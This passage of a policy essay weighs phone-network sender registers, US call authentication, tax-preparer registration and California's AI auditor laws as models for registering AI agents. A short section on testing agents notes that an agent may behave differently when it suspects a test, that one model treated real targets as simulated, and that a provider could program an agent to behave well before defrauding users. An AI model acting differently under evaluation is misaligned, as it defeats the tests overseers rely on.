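Phone networks can enforce a register much more strictly than TRUSTe or Twitter did, since a fraudster could still run a website without TRUSTe's seal or post on Twitter without a blue tick. Every call and text message has to pass through the phone networks, which can block or label whatever isn't listed, so recipients don't have to look anything up. Singapore keeps a register of the sender names that appear on text messages, while the United States keeps one of phone companies and has had more trouble keeping bad callers out.

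### How Singapore handles an unregistered name

A business that sends texts in bulk can replace its phone number with a name, called a sender ID. Where nobody controls these names, a fraudster can send a text as "YourBank", and the customer's phone will usually file it in the same thread as her bank's real messages.

Singapore set up a register of sender IDs in March 2022, after a surge in text-message scams. According to IMDA (2022), the country's communications regulator, networks blocked texts that misused a registered name, but joining was voluntary. Fraudsters could still use the name of an organisation that hadn't joined, or make one up.

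Since 31 January 2023, every organisation that wants to text people in Singapore under a name has had to register it. IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures* sets out the process:

1. The organisation registers the name using its Singapore company number. A foreign business has to set up a local subsidiary or branch first.
2. It sends its texts through an aggregator, a company that passes bulk messages to the phone networks. The aggregator must have a licence from IMDA and take part in the register.
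3. If a text comes in under an unregistered name, the recipient sees it labelled "Likely-SCAM".

IMDA compares the label to a spam folder because the text still arrives. According to Mobile World Live, IMDA first presented labelling as a step towards blocking all unregistered names, but the police were still describing labels in December 2024.

Names go to whoever applies first, though the register's operator may ask whether an applicant has a trademark or some other claim. A fraudster could try to register a name that resembles a bank's, but he would need a Singapore company and, if asked, a plausible claim to the name. According to IMDA, the number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by December 2023.

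Suppose the scammer texts the bank's customer in Singapore. If he uses her bank's registered name, the networks should block the message before it reaches her. If he invents a name such as "Bank Security", she sees "Likely-SCAM" instead. He can also text from an ordinary phone number, which the register doesn't cover, but then his message won't appear among her bank's real ones.

### How much of the fall the register caused

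IMDA reports that text-message scam cases fell by 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, when the voluntary register began, and by 70 percent in the three months after registration became compulsory.

Much of the first fall, of 64 percent, was probably a return to normal after an exceptionally bad quarter. Texts accounted for about 10 percent of Singapore's 23,933 scam cases in 2021, or roughly 600 cases a quarter. In the second quarter of 2022 they accounted for about 8 percent, or roughly 540 cases if scams were spread evenly over the first half of the year. That is only about a tenth below the quarterly average for 2021.

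The 70 percent fall is harder to dismiss, but IMDA gives no case numbers for it, and the register wasn't the only change. Networks had begun scanning texts for signs of fraud in 2022 and were already blocking known malicious links. IMDA had announced compulsory registration and the new filters as parts of one plan.

The longer series comes from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* and *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The 2021 figure for texts is an estimate based on IMDA's figure of 10 percent.

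| Year | All scam cases | Scammer made contact by text | Share of all cases | Scammer made contact on a messaging platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | about 2,400 | about 10% | – |
| 2024 | 51,501 | 1,285 | 2.5% | 15,145 |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 450 | 1.2% | 9,355 |

Text messages have become a minor channel for fraud in Singapore. But the 65 percent fall from 2024 to 2025 came after two years of compulsory registration, so it must have had other causes too. Cases on messaging platforms, which have no sender register, fell too, by 38 percent that year. Networks blocked around 40 million suspicious texts in 2025, and the major banks largely stopped texting one-time passwords for card payments.

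The best evidence that the controls on texts work is the fall in one scam, in which fraudsters pose as the Land Transport Authority and demand unpaid road charges. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams And Usage Of Online Messaging Channels* (2024) reports that cases fell significantly after registration became compulsory, but that criminals later "pivoted to other means". At least 17 people reported the scam in the first weeks of December 2024, with losses of at least S$33,000. The New Paper's *Don't fall prey* reports that more than half of them had received it through online messaging services such as Apple's iMessage or RCS, the internet-based successor to texting on Android phones.

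Fraudsters kept posing as the authority on iMessage and RCS, which the networks' controls don't cover, so they evidently hadn't lost interest in impersonating it. This makes it more likely that the controls caused the fall in texts. It doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the register and how much to the filters, because neither applies to those services.

### Blocking by default

Singapore has a stricter rule for phone calls that needs no register. Since December 2022, networks have blocked calls that come from abroad but display a Singapore number. About 700 million international calls displayed one in the first nine months of 2022. In the same months of 2023, the number fell 97 percent, to 18 million, and the networks blocked 12 million of those because they judged them to be fake.

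The fall was so large, and came so soon after a rule aimed at exactly these calls, that it is better evidence of cause than the figures for texts. Callers seem to have mostly stopped trying. But the figure measures calls, and the number of victims is what matters. In 2024, with the rule fully in force, 6,739 scam cases still began with a phone call.

One reason is that fraudsters who can't fake a local number can get a real one through shell companies or "mules", people who register SIM cards for them. The police cut off more than 9,200 scam-related mobile lines in 2023, 57,700 in 2024 and 105,000 in 2025. Some of this increase reflects more police work, but registering SIM cards to real people and companies hasn't kept fraudsters off the network. Since February 2026, nobody has been able to hold more than ten SIM cards on monthly contracts.

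### Where the fraud moved

iMessage and Google Messages show internet messages beside ordinary texts, so someone who has learned to trust the names on texts because of the register may trust a fake name on an internet message too. Fraudsters can also name a group chat after a registered sender, and the phone may show it among that sender's real texts.

By November 2025 the police had seen more than 120 cases in which fraudsters used these apps to pose as SingPost, the postal service, whose name was on the register. *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA), reports that the police responded by ordering both companies to block or filter accounts and group chats with names that imitate government agencies, and to display an unknown sender's phone number more prominently than the sender's chosen name. Both companies said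 they would comply. They could be fined up to S$1 million if they did not.

Fraudsters carried on and may have adapted again. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes iMessages about undelivered parcels that come from foreign numbers or from email addresses made of random characters. The senders no longer have a convincing name, but they claim in the message to be couriers, and some people still enter their card details.

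Scams in which the caller poses as a government official more than doubled in 2025, to 3,363 cases and S$242.9 million in losses, although the government had used a single protected name for its texts since July 2024. Fraudsters mostly carry out these scams by phone and WhatsApp. They may not be the same people who used to send scam texts, so the increase doesn't prove that fraudsters switched channels. It does show that protecting the government's name in one channel did not protect it in others. Cases fell in the first half of 2026.

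Nobody seems to have measured what share of the frauds that registers stop reappear in other channels. If that share is d, a register that stops N frauds in its own channel prevents N × (1 − d) overall. In the earlier illustrative calculation, automatic checks with good coverage stopped 547 of 1,000 frauds. If 40 percent of those frauds reached their victims through another channel, the checks would prevent about 328 overall.

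Displacement to other channels is probably incomplete, because calling people or running WhatsApp accounts that keep getting shut down takes more effort than sending a million texts. AI agents could reduce that difference, since they can hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Ireland and Australia

Ireland has a similar register. ComReg, its communications regulator, planned to label unregistered names "Likely Scam" from 3 July 2025 and block them from 3 October. Labelling began on time, but blocking was delayed, which ComReg's *Nuisance communications update* attributes to unresolved technical problems at several aggregators. In August 2026, ComReg's *SMS Sender ID Registry* (2026) still described blocking as deferred and reported 21,569 names on the register.

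Ireland could provide a cleaner test than Singapore because it introduced a register without a filter that scans texts for fraud, but there appear to be no before-and-after figures. ComReg, the Irish regulator, has estimated that scam calls and texts cost the country more than €300 million a year, but that estimate predates its latest report and doesn't isolate fake sender names. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland is 'only Anglosphere country' without SMS scam filter, warns ComReg* reports that the regulator now wants to consider further measures against scam texts, so it evidently doesn't think the register is enough.

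Australia's register took effect on 1 July 2026, which is too recent for results. Networks replace unregistered sender names with "Unverified" and block messages from Australian phone companies that don't take part. ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026) puts losses to text-message scams in the previous year at nearly A$18 million, the baseline for later comparison. Phone companies that break the rules risk penalties of up to A$250,000 per breach, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026).

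### Signed phone calls in the United States

The US system for authenticating calls, STIR/SHAKEN, attaches a digital signature to each call. The phone company where the call starts adds the signature and chooses one of three levels of "attestation":

| Level | What the phone company vouches for | Typical call |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use the number displayed | A bank calling from its own number |
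| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | A call centre displaying a client's number |
| C | Only the point where the call entered its network | A call from abroad |

Even level A doesn't show the bank's customer that her bank is calling. A fraudster can rent a number, get level A for it and then say he works for the bank. The signature helps against faked numbers and helps investigators find the phone company that let the call in.

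Many calls arrive without a signature. The telecoms company TNS reported in 2025 that the seven largest US carriers signed 86 percent of the traffic between them, 95 percent of it at level A. The figures for 2025 were almost the same, but smaller carriers signed only 17.5 percent of the calls between them, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*. Many smaller carriers still have older equipment that can't pass signatures on.

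There appears to be no national count of unwanted calls that arrive signed, but some are certainly signed at every level. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, tracks signed robocalls (automated calls, some of them lawful) that reach its customers. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) shows a sharp rise in robocalls signed at level B, and these rose again in February 2026. By August 2026 the numbers at each level were mostly steady, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

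TNS warned in its 2026 report that level A had also become less reliable because of faked numbers and poor signing by smaller carriers. One trick is to use a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and feeds internet calls into the mobile network. Each call appears to come from a customer using their own number, so the network may give it an A.

### The database of phone companies

Each US phone company must also file an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs. The entry gives important facts about the company and describes what it does to prevent illegal robocalls (FCC, 2026). Other phone companies may accept its calls only if it is in the database, so removal cuts it off from the US phone network (*FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2025).

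This default is much stricter than Singapore's label, but thousands of companies got on to the list with inadequate entries and stayed there. Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes An Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* reports that companies had to update their entries by 26 February 2024. The FCC found 2,411 deficient entries and set a new deadline of 31 December. It removed 185 companies in early August 2025 and another 1,203 on 25 August, 18 months after the original deadline.

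Some of these companies had probably just neglected their paperwork. But a company that wanted to carry scam calls could have filed a useless plan and kept its connection for a year and a half.

Blocking is fast once the FCC decides to act. On 2 September 2026, it removed 14 more companies and gave the rest of the industry two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026). Companies must now also recertify their entries every year, with the first deadline on 1 March 2026 (Nelson Mullins, *Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) Annual Recertification*, 2026). This should clear out abandoned entries, but dishonest companies can recertify as easily as honest ones.

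The FCC is trying to fix both the signatures and the database. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), published in May, proposes writing the three attestation levels into FCC rules, raising the standards for using them, and setting specific requirements for phone companies to know whose calls they accept. In July, the FCC voted on further proposals to stop bad actors from getting into the database.

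### Why Singapore seems to have done better

The comparison is rough because Singapore's figures cover victims who report a scam, while the US figures cover calls and phone companies. Singapore also had an easier problem, since only organisations that text under a name need a sender ID, and a few thousand registrations covered most of them. Everyone with a phone needs a number, so a network can't simply treat unfamiliar numbers as suspicious.

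The number of gatekeepers probably matters most. Singapore has a few mobile networks, and IMDA licenses the aggregators that supply them with bulk texts. In the United States, TransNexus's customers received signed calls from 1,557 other phone companies in February 2026. A scam caller needs only one of them to be careless or complicit. If each company had a 0.5 percent chance of being willing to carry the scammer's calls, about eight would carry them.

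The two systems also require different information at registration. A sender in Singapore needs an official company number and must register the specific name that people will see. A US phone company files information about itself, and the database doesn't list its callers. The AI AGENT Act would likewise register providers but not their agents.

The two systems also treat foreign traffic differently. Singapore's register covers foreign senders too, and its rule for calls relies on the fact that very few calls from abroad have a good reason to display a local number. In the US system, a call from abroad can enter through any willing US company, receive a C and still ring. Agents on foreign servers pose the same problem for a registry of AI agents.

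Faster removal would help the United States, but not much if a removed company's owners could simply start another.

### The cost to lawful senders

A label or block also affects honest senders that haven't registered or whose aggregator has made a mistake. Someone might miss a hospital appointment or a real fraud warning from their bank.

This worry proved practical in Ireland. Nicoletti (2025), who works on sender registers for a telecoms trade body, reports problems for businesses, messaging companies and the public in the first two weeks, even though more than 11,000 organisations had registered. Businesses and public bodies send an estimated 615 million automated texts a year in Ireland. If networks wrongly blocked 1 percent of them, about 17,000 lawful texts a day would not be delivered, so ComReg was probably right to delay.

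Labels do less damage than blocking, but they still cause problems. ACMA (2026) warned Australian businesses that customers might ignore or delete messages marked "Unverified". Phones also group these messages in a single thread, according to ACMA's *Important information for Australian telcos* (2025), so a reminder from a small dental practice that missed the announcement could appear between two scams. If most labelled messages come from legitimate businesses, people will learn to disregard the label.

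Singapore's requirement for a local company number is a barrier to both fraudsters and small foreign businesses that want to text a few hundred customers. The burden on these businesses is bearable because they can still text from an ordinary number. If an agent registry blocked everything unregistered, a small foreign developer would have no similar alternative.

In the United States, when the FCC removes a phone company from its database, none of the company's customers can get calls through, even those who have done nothing wrong. Removing a provider of AI agents from a registry would have the same effect on its honest users, so a registry would need to give them some warning, while blocking suspected fraudsters at once.

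### Which intermediaries could do this for agents

Large platforms are the closest equivalent to Singapore's phone networks. Websites can already check signed requests from agents, and the US bill would let big platforms refuse unregistered providers. Messaging platforms could also reserve the names of registered companies, so that only a bank's own accounts could use its name. Singapore has ordered Apple and Google to do something similar for government agencies. Extending that order to banks and couriers would be sensible.

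Reserved names don't help when a fraudster takes over an account that the victim already trusts. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police received 391 reports of scammers who used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money. An agent could run such an account, and its messages would look to the platform as if they came from the owner.

Checking users' identities has limits too. Singapore's code of practice for e-commerce platforms calls for platforms to check sellers against government records. But scam cases on Carousell, an online marketplace that the code covers, rose by 17 percent in the first half of 2026, with many buyers paying deposits for Pokémon cards that never arrived. Some of these sellers may have evaded the checks, but a seller can also cheat under a verified name.

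Payment companies are well placed to enforce a register because most frauds end in a payment. A bank or card network could refuse any payment that an agent attempts without a valid ID, which would help if a fraudster's agent obtained someone's account details. But victims made the transfer themselves in 81.8 percent of Singapore's scam cases in 2025, so the bank would have had no agent to check.

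It may be more useful for payment companies to control what the payer sees about the recipient. In June 2026 Singapore's banks stopped letting retail customers use nicknames on PayNow, an instant payment service, because scammers had used them to pose as genuine people or organisations. The change protects customers whether a person or an AI agent persuaded them to pay.

App stores could require providers to register before distributing their agents. The stores already review apps, but some victims in Singapore still downloaded fake investment apps from official stores. A store also has no control over an agent that runs on a rented server and contacts people by phone or email.

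Email has no gatekeeper like Singapore's phone networks. Large email providers filter spam and could check agents' signatures, but anyone can run a mail server, and no regulator decides who may send. Scammers also break into suppliers' real accounts, and messages sent from those accounts pass technical checks. Losses to business email compromise in Singapore nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, to S$57.3 million, while total scam losses fell. The number of cases also rose by 68 percent, so a single large theft is unlikely to explain the whole increase in losses.

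If a private chat is encrypted so that only the participants can read it, the platform can check the account but not the messages. Fraudsters can also move a conversation to wherever checks are weakest. In one common scam, a fraudster emails an employee while posing as their boss, asks for their mobile number and continues on WhatsApp.

Singapore's major banks have found a partial solution to the lack of gatekeepers. When a bank calls a customer, its app notifies her, so she can tell whether the call is genuine. The bank could do the same whenever one of its AI agents contacts her, through any channel and without a registry. This would help only customers who have the app and know that a genuine call always comes with a notification.

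## Registration without a test of competence

If banks, platforms and phone networks managed to block every unregistered agent, the remaining agents would all have known providers, but some would still be incompetent or dishonest. Similarly, the United States has required all paid tax preparers to register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, since 2011, but most of them have never had to pass a test.

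### A number for every tax preparer

Americans pay someone to prepare more than half of all individual tax returns. Anyone paid to do this must get a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN) from the IRS, renew it every year and put it on the returns they prepare. Lawyers and certified public accountants have also qualified for a state licence, and enrolled agents, who are tax specialists, generally have to pass a three-part exam and take courses every year. For preparers with none of these credentials, the PTIN is the main federal requirement. Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* reports that more than 684,000 preparers had registered by the start of 2026 and that about 56 percent of them had no professional credential.

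In 2011 the IRS issued rules that would have required these preparers to pass an exam and take annual courses. Those who did would have become "registered tax return preparers", so "registered" would have meant that they had passed an exam.

Three independent preparers sued before the exam became compulsory. The IRS had relied on a law that lets it regulate people who represent others before the Treasury. In February 2014, a federal appeals court decided in *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al* (Kavanaugh, 2014) that this law did not cover preparing tax returns. The decision, usually known as *Loving v. IRS*, ended compulsory testing but left the PTIN in place, so the IRS had what Friedman calls registration instead of the licensing it had tried to introduce.

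Congress could give the IRS the power it lacks, but had not done so by February 2026. That month, senators from both parties introduced a bill to set minimum requirements for tax preparers, according to *Improved IRS oversight of tax preparers could benefit taxpayers, says GAO report* from Don't Mess With Taxes. Opponents argue that such rules would drive small offices out of business and help large tax preparation companies, CFO Dive reports. Friedman had the same worry about licensing in general.

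### What undercover investigators found

In early 2014, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as taxpayers at 19 tax preparation offices. They played either a waitress or a mechanic and answered the preparers' questions from a script. GAO had worked out the correct return for each character with tax experts. McTigue (2014), in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, reported that only two of the 19 preparers calculated the right refund:

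| Calculated refund, compared with the correct amount | Preparers |
|---|---|
| $52 too low | 1 |
| Correct, to within $1 | 2 |
| $17 to $100 too high | 5 |
| $654 too high | 4 |
| $2,677 to $3,718 too high | 7 |

Twelve preparers left out income that did not appear on the employer's tax form, such as cash tips. In three of the ten relevant visits, the preparer claimed a tax credit for a child who didn't qualify. Some preparers also failed to give an accurate PTIN, which is their registration number.

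Most of these mistakes were in the client's favor. A client whose refund is $3,718 too large has no reason to complain until the IRS asks for the money back, perhaps years later. A registry that relies on complaints would therefore have trouble finding bad preparers, or agents that claim tax credits their users aren't entitled to.

GAO chose the 19 offices at random, but only from chains with at least ten offices in one metropolitan area, in a state that doesn't regulate preparers. Its count of 17 wrong answers is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly 100% among chain offices in that area. GAO says the results can't be generalised to the industry. It also didn't send the investigators to accountants or lawyers, so the visits can't show whether people who had passed an exam would have done better.

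They are also weak evidence about the effect of the PTIN. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006) reported mistakes in all 19 visits to chain offices before the number became compulsory. The two investigations show no sign of a large improvement, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest one. TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers* reproduces GAO's more recent finding that IRS data show similar error rates over time.

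### Oregon's exam and newer investigations

The best evidence that a test helps comes from Oregon and California, which have regulated tax preparers since the 1970s. Both states require preparers to register and take courses, but only Oregon makes them all pass a state test. In 2008, GAO analysed IRS audits of 2001 returns, adjusting for other factors likely to affect accuracy. McTigue reports that the odds of an accurate return were 72 percent higher with an Oregon preparer than with one elsewhere in the country. If 40 percent of comparable returns elsewhere were accurate, this would mean about 53 percent in Oregon.

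California's returns were less likely to be accurate than those in the rest of the country, even though California required preparers to register and most other states did not. A comparison of two states isn't conclusive, because Oregon may have differed in ways GAO couldn't measure. But it suggests that registration and compulsory courses are not enough.

The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit group that wants federal oversight of preparers, ran a larger undercover study during the 2025 filing season. Its testers made 53 visits to preparers without credentials in six states and obtained 25 returns. Thomson Reuters' *New report fuels calls to regulate uncredentialed tax preparers* reports that the returns were consistently incorrect and that some preparers refused to do the work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions,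 review shows*, the errors included invented deductions. Inventing deductions goes beyond incompetence, and an exam would not stop a preparer who knows the rules and breaks them.

The group also cites IRS figures for audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-income workers. Returns from preparers without credentials accounted for over 92 percent of the dollar value of corrections for 2020. That share partly reflects how many of the returns claiming the credit these preparers handle and which returns the IRS chooses to audit, so it isn't an error rate.

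Some preparers, known as "ghost preparers," avoid the system by leaving their name and PTIN off the returns they are paid to prepare, so that each client appears to have prepared her own. The IRS can't reject every return that has no PTIN, because millions of people do their own taxes. Websites have the same difficulty with agents that pass as human visitors. Unlike the IRS, the client knows she paid somebody, and she could refuse to file a return the preparer won't sign.

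### Colorado's registered psychotherapists

Until 14 July 2020, Colorado let people practise psychotherapy without a licence if they joined a state list. They had to give a state board their name, address and educational qualifications, among other details, according to the Colorado Revised Statutes (*C.R.S. Section 12-245-703*). The board recorded their qualifications but didn't require any in particular. By contrast, the state's 2020 law on mental health professions requires 2,000 hours of supervised practice for a professional counsellor's licence, including at least 1,500 hours face to face with clients.

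Colorado called these therapists "unlicensed psychotherapists" until Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 11-187* (2011) renamed them "registered psychotherapists". The bill also renamed the State Grievance Board the State Board of Registered Psychotherapists. It let the board give applicants an online exam (Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2011 SB187 Amended* (2011)). The exam probably covered the state's rules rather than the ability to treat patients, like the law exams the bill allowed for psychologists and social workers.

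The 2020 law restored the old name. It also closed the list to newcomers but let existing members continue to practise, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Sunset Mental Health Professionals*. Both laws followed "sunset" reviews, in which Colorado officials periodically examine whether and how the state should keep regulating an occupation.

Neither name change affected what the therapists had to know. But a client who saw "registered psychotherapist" on a door in 2015 could easily have taken it for a qualification, while "unlicensed psychotherapist" is hard to misread. A registry of agents could avoid the same confusion by calling its basic category "untested agents".

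Closing the list doesn't prove that registered therapists harmed more people than licensed ones. Proving that would require complaint rates for both groups, adjusted for the kinds of clients they saw. Even adjusted rates could mislead, because clients may not recognise poor therapy or may be too ashamed to report abuse.

Colorado kept the existing list public and kept a board to oversee the people on it, which was sensible because they were still seeing clients. If a government later decided to test agents, it would face the same choice between removing thousands of untested agents at once and letting them operate for years beside tested ones.

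### The disclaimer for registered advisers

US financial advisory firms that call themselves "registered" must tell clients that registration does not imply a certain level of skill or training. The SEC's *Amendments to Form ADV* (2010) requires this statement on the cover page of the brochure that firms must give clients about their business. The rules covered more than 11,000 firms, which managed over $38 trillion for more than 14 million clients.

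State law requires many individual advisers to pass an exam. But the SEC's registration of the firm doesn't show that a particular adviser there has passed one, so the disclaimer is accurate.

It is less clear whether clients take the sentence in. The cover page is a good place for it, because anyone who opens the brochure will probably see it. But FINRA's foundation found that few investors read documents of this kind in full, and even a client who reads the sentence may take it for legal boilerplate. A fair test would show the brochure to some people with the sentence and to others without it, then ask both groups what registration proves.

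The disclaimer may also reach clients too late. A firm can call itself a "registered investment adviser" on its website and business cards, and a client may decide to hire it before she gets the brochure with the disclaimer. An AI agent could present its registration and the disclaimer in the same message, but a dishonest one would leave out the disclaimer, so the recipient's phone or the platform would have to add it.

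### What an agent's entry leaves open

A tax preparer who registers in January is still the same person in April, but an agent's provider can replace the underlying model overnight. The new model may handle money less carefully or be easier to trick with hidden instructions, and the registry would still show the same provider and number. Changing the agent's instructions or giving it access to a bank account could matter just as much.

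The registry could require providers to report such changes, but the deadline would have to be short. If it allowed 90 days, a provider could use two or three models before anyone updated the entry. Listing the model each agent uses would also help, because the registry could then warn everyone whose agent depended on a model if researchers found a dangerous flaw in it.

A tax preparer's PTIN belongs to an individual, but an AI agent's provider may be a shell company that has no money and can dissolve when complaints arrive, or a foreign company that ignores American courts. Requiring a local representative would give victims somewhere to send legal papers, but not necessarily anyone who can pay. If a user has lost $3,000, and has an 80 percent chance of winning her case and a 10 percent chance of collecting if she wins, her claim is worth an average of $240, which is probably less than it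 would cost to bring.

A user who sees that an agent is registered may also give it more power. She might let it spend $2,000 without asking her, or stop reading the confirmations it sends. This false assurance is worse than the kind that leads someone to choose the wrong builder, because the agent can use its extra authority many times before she notices a problem.

The user usually bears the loss. A taxpayer is responsible for her return even if she paid someone else to prepare it. If the preparer inflated her refund by $3,718, she has to repay the money, normally with interest and sometimes with a penalty. She can try to recover her costs from the preparer, but the PTIN on the return doesn't entitle her to compensation. The US bill likewise doesn't specify who bears the loss when a registered agent makes a purchase its user didn't want.

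### What regulators gain from a register

Despite these weaknesses, the PTIN is useful because the IRS can use it to group returns by preparer and find patterns in their errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful preparer puts a false deduction on 5 percent of returns by mistake. The IRS could then learn little about a preparer from one false deduction. But if auditors find it on six out of ten returns with the same PTIN, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a careful preparer would make that many mistakes only about 3 times in a million. The preparer might be dishonest or have misunderstood the rule, but the IRS should contact him in either case.

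This could work even better for agents. One program may serve thousands of people and repeat the same mistake for many of them, so complaints would add up quickly if they all reached the same office. The registry would need to identify the agent as well as the provider, or complaints about one bad product would be mixed with those about the provider's twenty good ones.

A register also gives officials an address for each preparer. The IRS sends warning letters to preparers it suspects, calls or visits them, audits their clients and imposes penalties. It can't do most of this with a ghost preparer until somebody identifies him. But addresses are of limited use without enough staff to follow up. GAO found in 2022 that the IRS programme for preparers who make errors with certain tax credits could reach only a small fraction of them. Accounting Today reports that the IRS rarely imposes penalties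 on preparers and collects them even more rarely.

A PTIN would be more effective if the IRS could easily revoke it. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, wants Congress to let the agency revoke the PTINs of preparers who breach minimum standards. It would then be illegal for them to prepare returns for money, though some would presumably continue without signing the returns. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) repeats an earlier recommendation that Congress let the IRS set professional standards for all paid preparers. Congress has left this gap in the IRS's powers open for more than a decade, so a registry of AI agents should have the power to remove providers, and clear grounds for doing so, from the start.

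### California's laws on AI auditors

A government could go beyond registration by having experts test agents, but it would then need to know which experts to trust. California adopted two laws on this in September 2026. Both concern people who audit AI systems, which could include agents:

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | "Independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks | Anyone who sells audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law |
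| How they get in | A state agency approves their qualifications, methods and independence | They submit their details and pay a fee |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, from 1 January 2029 |
| How they lose their status | The agency must write procedures for suspension and termination | The agency can remove them after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem |

SB 813 creates a form of certification for auditors. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, so it is too early to judge how strict they will be. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an approved organisation charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor that fails too many clients may still lose business to a more lenient one, as TRUSTe might have done if it had been stricter with its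 members.

AB 1405 has the same weakness as the PTIN, but at the level of auditors. An auditor must supply a business name, contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and its standard procedures, but it doesn't have to pass a test. The law requires auditors to assign people who are collectively competent to do the work, but nobody checks this before an auditor registers, so the scheme is what Friedman calls registration.

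AB 1405 does require auditors to do more than register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the previous 12 months. They must explain in their reports what they couldn't assess, and keep their evidence for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. Licensed accountants can meet many of these duties by following their profession's own rules, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them.

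The law also requires auditors to display their registration number in all their advertising, but the statement that California doesn't recommend or endorse them is required only on the agency's website. Many customers will therefore see the number and never the disclaimer, which scammers already exploit with FinCEN registrations. Requiring the number and disclaimer to appear together would cost almost nothing.

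Running the register may be expensive for a small profession. The California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* estimated the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency set fees that cover its reasonable costs. If the register cost that much, 200 auditors would each have to pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year to cover it, while 2,000 auditors would each have to pay $2,500 to $5,000.

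OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposed them, arguing that SB 813 was premature and did not do enough to ensure that the organisations the state approves are competent and credible. BSA represents companies that might have to pay for such audits, but its objection is reasonable until the agency publishes its criteria.

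Neither law would have helped the bank's customer. SB 813 doesn't require any company to have its AI audited, and AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. A fraudster would not hire an auditor. An honest bank could get an audit, which might reveal that its agent was easy to trick or gave out customers' details too readily.

### Testing the agents themselves

Undercover tests would be much cheaper for agents than for tax preparers. GAO had to send investigators to 19 offices, whereas a regulator could test an agent on thousands of invented customers in an afternoon. The number of tests matters because a perfect score on a few proves little. If an agent passed all of 19 random tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 3,000 tests, all passed, the limit would be about 0.1 percent.

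The regulator could repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model. It could also run them without warning, so that the provider couldn't submit a careful agent and release a different one. The main difficulty is that an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated, and a model could also behave well because it thinks an examiner is watching. Regulators could reduce this problem by basing the tests on ordinary transactions.

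Competence tests would be better at finding errors and weak defences than at finding fraud. A dishonest provider could program its agent to behave well for six months and then send customers to a fake shop. Certification should therefore expire, and complaints should trigger a new test.

### Compulsory insurance

Unlike testing, insurance provides money after something goes wrong. If the law required every provider to insure its agents, a user could be compensated even if the provider had no assets. Insurers would also have a reason to examine providers before covering them and to charge careless ones more.

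For routine mistakes, the cost might be modest. Suppose an agent has 10,000 users, and each year one in 1,000 of them suffers an unwanted purchase of $900. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.001 × $900 = $9,000 a year.

If the insurer added 30 percent for its costs and profit, the premium would be $11,700, or $1.17 per user.

But agents' mistakes may not be independent. If a faulty update made the agent buy something unwanted for 5 percent of its users on the same day, they would lose $450,000. Many agents use the same model, so one flaw could produce claims against dozens of providers at once. Insurers might respond with high premiums or low payout limits. They would probably also want to know before a provider changed its model, which would give the provider a stronger reason to report changes than a registry's deadline would.

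The amount of coverage also matters. California requires its tax preparers to hold a $5,000 surety bond, which would cover one error as large as the worst in GAO's visits, but not losses across a whole office's clients. A fixed sum would be even less adequate for an agent with a million users.

Fraud is harder to insure than mistakes. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured company, so a victim of a fraudulent provider might get nothing. The law could require insurers to pay victims anyway and then seek repayment from the provider. Honest providers would pay for this through higher premiums. Insurers would also refuse applicants they couldn't identify, and perhaps some start-ups with unusual products.

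Compulsory insurance also doesn't cover an agent whose provider ignores the law. Britain has the same problem with uninsured drivers, so its motor insurers pay for a fund that compensates the victims. A similar fund for agents would be much harder to run, because anyone who lost money online might say an agent had caused it.

### Liability with or without registration

The law could make providers responsible for certain losses whether or not they had registered. If an agent spent $900 without its user's permission, a registered provider would have to refund the money, and an unregistered one would owe the same refund plus any penalty for failing to register. Registration would help the user find the provider.

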